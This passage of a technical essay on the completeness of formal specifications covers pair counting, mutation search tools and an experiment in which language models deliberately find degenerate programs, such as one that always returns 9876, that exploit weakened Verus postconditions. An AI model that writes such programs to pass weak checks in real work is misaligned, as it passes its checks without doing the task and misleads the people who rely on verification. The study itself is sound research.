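Under (1), the result can be any number from a to 3, so there are 4 − a possible results for each input. A function has one result for each input, so the numbers of possibilities multiply. For each of the four values of b, the four inputs give 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 combinations. The specification therefore allows 24⁴ = 331,776 functions, only one of which is the maximum.

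We count input-output pairs by adding the choices instead. Each value of b contributes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 pairs, for a total of 40. Of these, 16 give the maximum and 24 don't.

Under (2), each input (a, b) has 4 − m allowed outputs, where m is the larger of a and b. One input has m = 0, three have m = 1, five have m = 2 and seven have m = 3. This gives 4 × 3³ × 2⁵ × 1⁷ = 3,456 functions, but only 4 + 9 + 10 + 7 = 30 input-output pairs.

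| Specification | Functions admitted | Pairs admitted | Wrong pairs if the maximum was wanted | Wrong pairs if any upper bound on a was wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) | 331,776 | 40 | 24 | 0 |
| (2) | 3,456 | 30 | 14 | 0 |
| (3) | 1 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns show Ana's and Ben's verdicts. Ana would object to 24 of the 40 pairs that (1) admits, and Ben would object to none, so even a complete list of pairs doesn't settle whether anything is wrong with the specification.

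Searching pairs misses nothing that a search of programs would find. As the one-point patch showed, if any program satisfies the specification, a degenerate one exists exactly when the specification admits an unacceptable pair. So there are no degenerate programs relative to intent I exactly when

A_S(x) ⊆ A_I(x) for every allowed x.

This inclusion condition is a goal a search can reach. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) describe it as the specification rejecting all unintended outputs. They call this completeness, as Xie and colleagues do, but *VerusEval* uses "soundness" for the corresponding comparison with a reference specification. Huang and colleagues also express completeness as an inclusion, but they use an existing program's outputs in place of the intended ones.

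### Looking for unacceptable pairs

Feng and colleagues' tool, LeetProof, looks for such pairs before anyone has written a program. A language model drafts a Lean specification and about ten test cases. For each test input, the tool generates other outputs, some at random and some by slightly changing the expected one, such as by flipping a Boolean or deleting a list element. It then checks whether the postcondition accepts any of them.

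In one example, a method should return true if an array is sorted or is a rotation of a sorted array. The draft postcondition required only that the array have this property whenever the result is true. For the array 1, 2, 3, the expected result is true, but the postcondition also accepts false. A method that always returns false would therefore pass. The tool found this by flipping one Boolean, without having to write the method.

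Feng and colleagues also ran the checks on the reference specifications of VERINA and CLEVER. Within a day, they found problems in 13 VERINA entries and 18 CLEVER entries using a laptop. Finding the VERINA problems took nine minutes. Comparing specifications by formal proof took about eight hours and raised the VERINA total to 16.

A search like this takes little compute and is well worth running, but it doesn't justify a claim of completeness. The later audit by Sosso and colleagues found faults in many more CLEVER entries than LeetProof did, although it also counted kinds of error that LeetProof didn't check for. When LeetProof finds no counterexample, it puts a placeholder where the proof would be and continues, so a pass means only that random sampling found no counterexample. LeetProof also treats each test as having only one correct output. If a task accepts the position of any 5 in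 the input, for example, the tool would report a correct specification as too weak.

Some pairs also remain undecided because the verifier can prove neither that the postcondition accepts the output nor that it rejects it. *Spec-Harness* (2026) counts a wrong output as rejected only if the verifier proves both that the precondition allows the input and that the postcondition excludes the output. Counting undecided pairs as rejected would overstate how much the search has ruled out.

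### Four ways to close a search

Software testers have a similar problem in deciding when to stop testing. Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, describe an adequacy criterion as a stopping rule, such as "stop when the tests have run every statement". An early proposal was that a good criterion should be reliable and valid. Reliable means that if a program passes one test set that meets the criterion, it passes all of them. Valid means that for every error, some test set that meets the criterion reveals it. But researchers soon recognised that no computable criterion has both properties and turned to approximations. Zhu and colleagues add that in practice testing often stops when time or money runs out.

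Specifications have no perfect stopping rule either, because with unbounded integers, no algorithm can decide in every case whether one formula admits a pair that another excludes. A search can still end with a definite claim in at least four ways.

The strongest claim of completeness comes from proving that the specification is determinate, meaning it allows only one function, and having a named person check and accept that function's outputs. The proof shows that all verified programs return the same output for each allowed input. The check is essential because a determinate specification can still define the wrong function.

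The proof may take some work. Dafny could not confirm 72 of the determinate specifications in Silva and colleagues' dataset without extra proof text. It stopped after a median of 3.7 seconds, which suggests that more time would not have helped. The added text had a median length of 32 lines, and 59 of the 72 specifications needed a recursive lemma, an auxiliary statement whose proof uses the same statement for smaller cases.

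A proof can also complete the search for a permissive specification, if someone has a fuller formula they trust. The proof must show that every output the specification admits also satisfies that formula. *VerusEval* attempted such proofs against its reference specifications. Of 4,749 verified files that passed every available test case, it proved the specification at least as strong as the reference for 3,737 (78.7%). The other 21% aren't necessarily faulty, because a failed proof is not a counterexample. The comparison also covers inputs that the precondition excludes, so it can fail because of differences that don't matter.

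Another way to complete the search is to check every pair in a finite domain, as in the count for Max. This supports the claim that there are no unacceptable pairs within the bounds. But the number of pairs quickly becomes too large for a human to judge. If a, b and the result can each be anything from 0 to 255, specification (1) admits 8,421,376 pairs. A computer can list them easily, but it also needs a rule for judging them.

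If the real inputs go beyond the bounds, one needs a reason to think that larger inputs behave like smaller ones. *Finding Bugs with Specification-Based Testing is Easy!* (2021) tested programs in the language Whiley on all inputs up to various sizes, or samples of them, and found that increasing the size brought diminishing returns. That is a good reason to start with small inputs, but a large one could still reveal a fault, so *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety* (2023) warns that proofs for small inputs can easily give false confidence. It looks for a completeness threshold, which is a bound where checking the cases within it is provably enough for all cases.

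Max has a very low threshold. Its three postconditions and Ana's intent depend only on how a, b and the result compare with each other. Any three natural numbers compare in the same way as some three numbers from 0 to 2. For instance, 40, 7 and 40 compare like 1, 0 and 1. If checking the 27 combinations of numbers from 0 to 2 finds no unacceptable pair, there is none among the natural numbers. The argument would fail if the postcondition made an exception for a = 3953 and b = 11, because no small input would trigger the exception.

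A search can also end when it has tried every mutation on a fixed list. One can then say that none of the mutated programs both satisfies the specification and differs from the original on the inputs tried. Similarly, Bergadano and Gunetti (1996), in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, follow Budd and Angluin in calling a test set adequate relative to a set of alternative programs if it distinguishes the tested program from every alternative that behaves differently. An adequate test set can establish the tested program's correctness only if at least one of the alternatives is correct. Without a written specification, they say, the correct program is just "the one the tester has in mind".

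For specifications, the list has to include a program that exploits the gap. A list containing only `return 0` would not reveal any problem with specification (2), although 14 of the 30 pairs that specification admits in the small domain are wrong for Ana.

Mutants that pass the verifier need further checking, because many of them behave exactly like the original program. *MutDafny* (2025), which describes the mutation tool that DafnyCert builds on, generated 118,458 mutants of 794 Dafny programs. Manual inspection of a sample of the survivors revealed five weaknesses in the specifications. The study exhausted its list of mutations but did not judge every survivor, so it could not establish whether the rest reveal weaknesses too.

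Finally, the specification's owner can accept or prohibit every difference the search finds. The specification may continue to admit an output the owner accepts, but if the owner prohibits one, someone strengthens the specification and restarts the search. TiCoder, which Lahiri describes, also lets the user answer "Undef", presumably when the behavior is undefined. That answer may mean the precondition should exclude the input.

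Ana can close the search on the small domain with two decisions. The search first finds that (1) allows 0 for the input (0, 1). She prohibits this by adding `result >= b`, which reduces the number of wrong pairs from 24 to 14. The search then finds that 1 is still allowed for (0, 0). She prohibits this too by requiring the result to equal a or b, which leaves no wrong pairs. Ben can accept all 40 pairs under (1) at once by stating his rule.

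This ending is only as thorough as the search for differences. *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles* (2021) describes a procedure with a precise stopping point. The procedure finds a function that fits all the examples so far, then searches for another that also fits them but gives a different output on some new input. It obtains the right output for that input, adds it to the examples and repeats. When no such input is left, the examples have narrowed the candidates to a single function, and the procedure checks whether that function is correct. If the search for differences relies on sampling instead, the owner can claim only to have ruled on every difference it found. The regress about intent also stops at the owner's rulings.

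### What DafnyCert's search missed

DafnyCert's automatic search failed to find a witness for 268 of the 3,323 permissive specifications, or about 8%. Witnesses existed for all 268, since Silva and colleagues or their AI agent later produced them.

| What happened | Specifications |
|---|---|
| The input generator failed | 9 |
| The tool produced no mutants | 7 |
| The tool found no valid inputs | 107 |
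| It found fewer than 50 valid inputs and no difference in outputs | 49 |
| It found at least 50 valid inputs and no difference in outputs | 96 |

For the 123 specifications in the first three rows, the tool never got as far as comparing the outputs of two programs. Reporting "no witness found" for these searches would be true but very misleading.

Valid inputs can be hard to generate. The ladder task requires a strictly increasing list of positive heights, which random numbers almost never form. DafnyCert detects common preconditions like this one and builds inputs that satisfy them. Without this feature, it would have found no valid input for another 346 methods. It still has trouble with less common preconditions, such as those defined by recursion.

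The 96 specifications in the last row are more worrying, because those searches looked reasonably thorough. Each had at least 50 valid inputs and some mutants that passed the verifier. Either the inputs missed the cases where the outputs differ, or the surviving mutants behaved exactly like the original. Silva and colleagues suggest aiming inputs at boundary values and building mutants from outputs that the specification admits. Building mutants this way would bring the method closer to a search of pairs.

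The verifier's rejection of every mutant turned out to be poor evidence that a specification is determinate. Among the methods for which DafnyCert found no certificate, the verifier rejected every mutant for 32, and 21 of those had permissive specifications. Conversely, 61 of the 72 determinate specifications that needed extra proof had at least one mutant that passed, because some mutants don't change the program's behavior.

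A longer list of mutation operators can make a time-limited search worse. On a sample of 491 methods, the search found 381 witnesses with the full list and 402 with the reduced list of 12. It ran out of time on 96 methods with the full list and on 17 with the reduced list. So anyone who reports which list a search used should also report whether the search reached the end of it.

### An experiment with known gaps

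In September 2026, Agrawal measured how well language models find gaps in Verus specifications by deliberately weakening one postcondition in each of 12 programming-contest tasks from VeriContest. The remaining specification still meaningfully restricted the output in five tasks, but in the other seven it no longer related the output to the input.

Four language models then looked for programs that would exploit the gaps. A program counted as a witness if it passed a test with four parts:

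1. It verifies under the weakened specification.
2. It fails to verify once the original postcondition is restored.
3. It compiles and runs.
4. It gives a wrong output on at least one official test case.

Part 2 relies on the original postcondition and part 4 on the official outputs, so both require knowing the intended answer. The test is therefore extrinsic, and nobody could apply it to a specification whose full version is unknown. Part 4 is necessary because a correct program might also fail part 2 if the verifier can't find the proof.

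One task is to find the next year after a given one in which all four digits are different. After 1987, the answer is 2013. The weakened specification no longer required the earliest such year, so a degenerate program that always returns 9876 satisfied it.

Each model had three runs per task with each search method, for a total of 144 runs per method. A run consisted of three calls to the model, and only the most promising of the three programs was kept.

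| How the model searched | Runs that produced a witness |
|---|---|
| Three independent attempts, no feedback | 85 (59.0%) |
| Revisions with placeholder feedback | 71 (49.3%) |
| Revisions with real feedback | 39 (27.1%) |
| Revisions after assessing its own program | 34 (23.6%) |

The real feedback told the model whether its last program had compiled, verified and passed the visible tests. The instructions still asked for a wrong program, but such feedback normally helps a model correct its mistakes, and this search needed those mistakes. Agrawal concludes that the feedback suppressed the witnesses. The placeholder condition supports this. It used the same sequence of revisions but replaced each result with "not evaluated", and the difference between it and real feedback makes up about 70% of the gap between independent attempts and real feedback.

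Syntax errors, which were more common with real feedback, caused some of the gap. After automatic syntax repair, the figures were 63.2% for independent attempts and 36.1% for real feedback, so most of the gap remained. Independent attempts did better with all four models and on 11 of the 12 tasks.

The effect did not appear in Dafny or Lean. In Dafny, the stronger models nearly always succeeded with either method, while Qwen3-Coder succeeded in 23 of 24 cases with feedback and 21 without. On 24 Lean tasks from VERINA, there were 14 successes out of 48 with feedback, and 12 and 8 out of 48 in two separate sets of runs without it. Because the effect appeared only in Verus, on just 12 tasks, it is a reason to try independent attempts in a similar setting but does not support a general rule against feedback.

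Every specification in the experiment had a gap, so every run that found nothing was a miss. This happened in 41% of the runs with independent attempts and 73% of those with real feedback. Agrawal repeated the independent search 48 hours later with the same prompts and settings. It again produced 85 witnesses, but each search succeeded in 11 cases where the other failed. Together they covered 96 of the 144 cases, so repeating the same search was worthwhile.

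A separate part of the study tested what happens if nobody finds the gap. Claude Sonnet 5 received a task's description, its weakened specification and some test cases, and had to write a program that satisfied the specification and passed the tests. It made three attempts at each of 16 tasks. Of the 48 programs, 42 verified under the weakened specifications, but only 14 verified under the restored ones. Some of the 28 that verified only under the weakened specifications may have been correct programs that Verus could not verify, but probably not most of them, because 44 of 48 attempts succeeded when the model had the full specification from the start.

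Witnesses also helped to repair the specifications. When the model used witnesses from the two independent searches to strengthen them, 37 and 39 of 48 later programs met the full specification. With programs from the feedback search, 30 did. (For three tasks, that search had found few or no witnesses, so the repair used its best available program, which may not have been a witness.)

### How to state the result

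A useful completeness statement names the search method, its bounds and the judge. It also reports any undecided pairs and, for a search that relies on sampling, how often the same method finds gaps that are known to exist. For Ana's final version of Max, specification (3), it could read:

> Ana accepts an output only if it is the larger of a and b, or their common value if they are equal. A program listed all 64 combinations of a, b and result with values from 0 to 3 and evaluated the postcondition on each. The specification admits 16 combinations, and Ana accepts all of them. The postcondition and Ana's rule only compare the three numbers with each other, so this finding holds for all natural numbers. The search did not consider speed or how a program computes its output.

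For a larger method, where exhaustive search is impossible and no proof is available, an unsuccessful run of DafnyCert would support a weaker statement:

DafnyCert applied 12 mutation operators, finished the list within its 300-second limit, and ran every verified mutant on 200 valid inputs. It found no difference between the mutants' outputs and those of the original program, which the method's owner trusts. On benchmark methods with specifications known to be permissive, the same search found a witness in 91.9% of cases. The specification may still admit outputs that the owner would reject.
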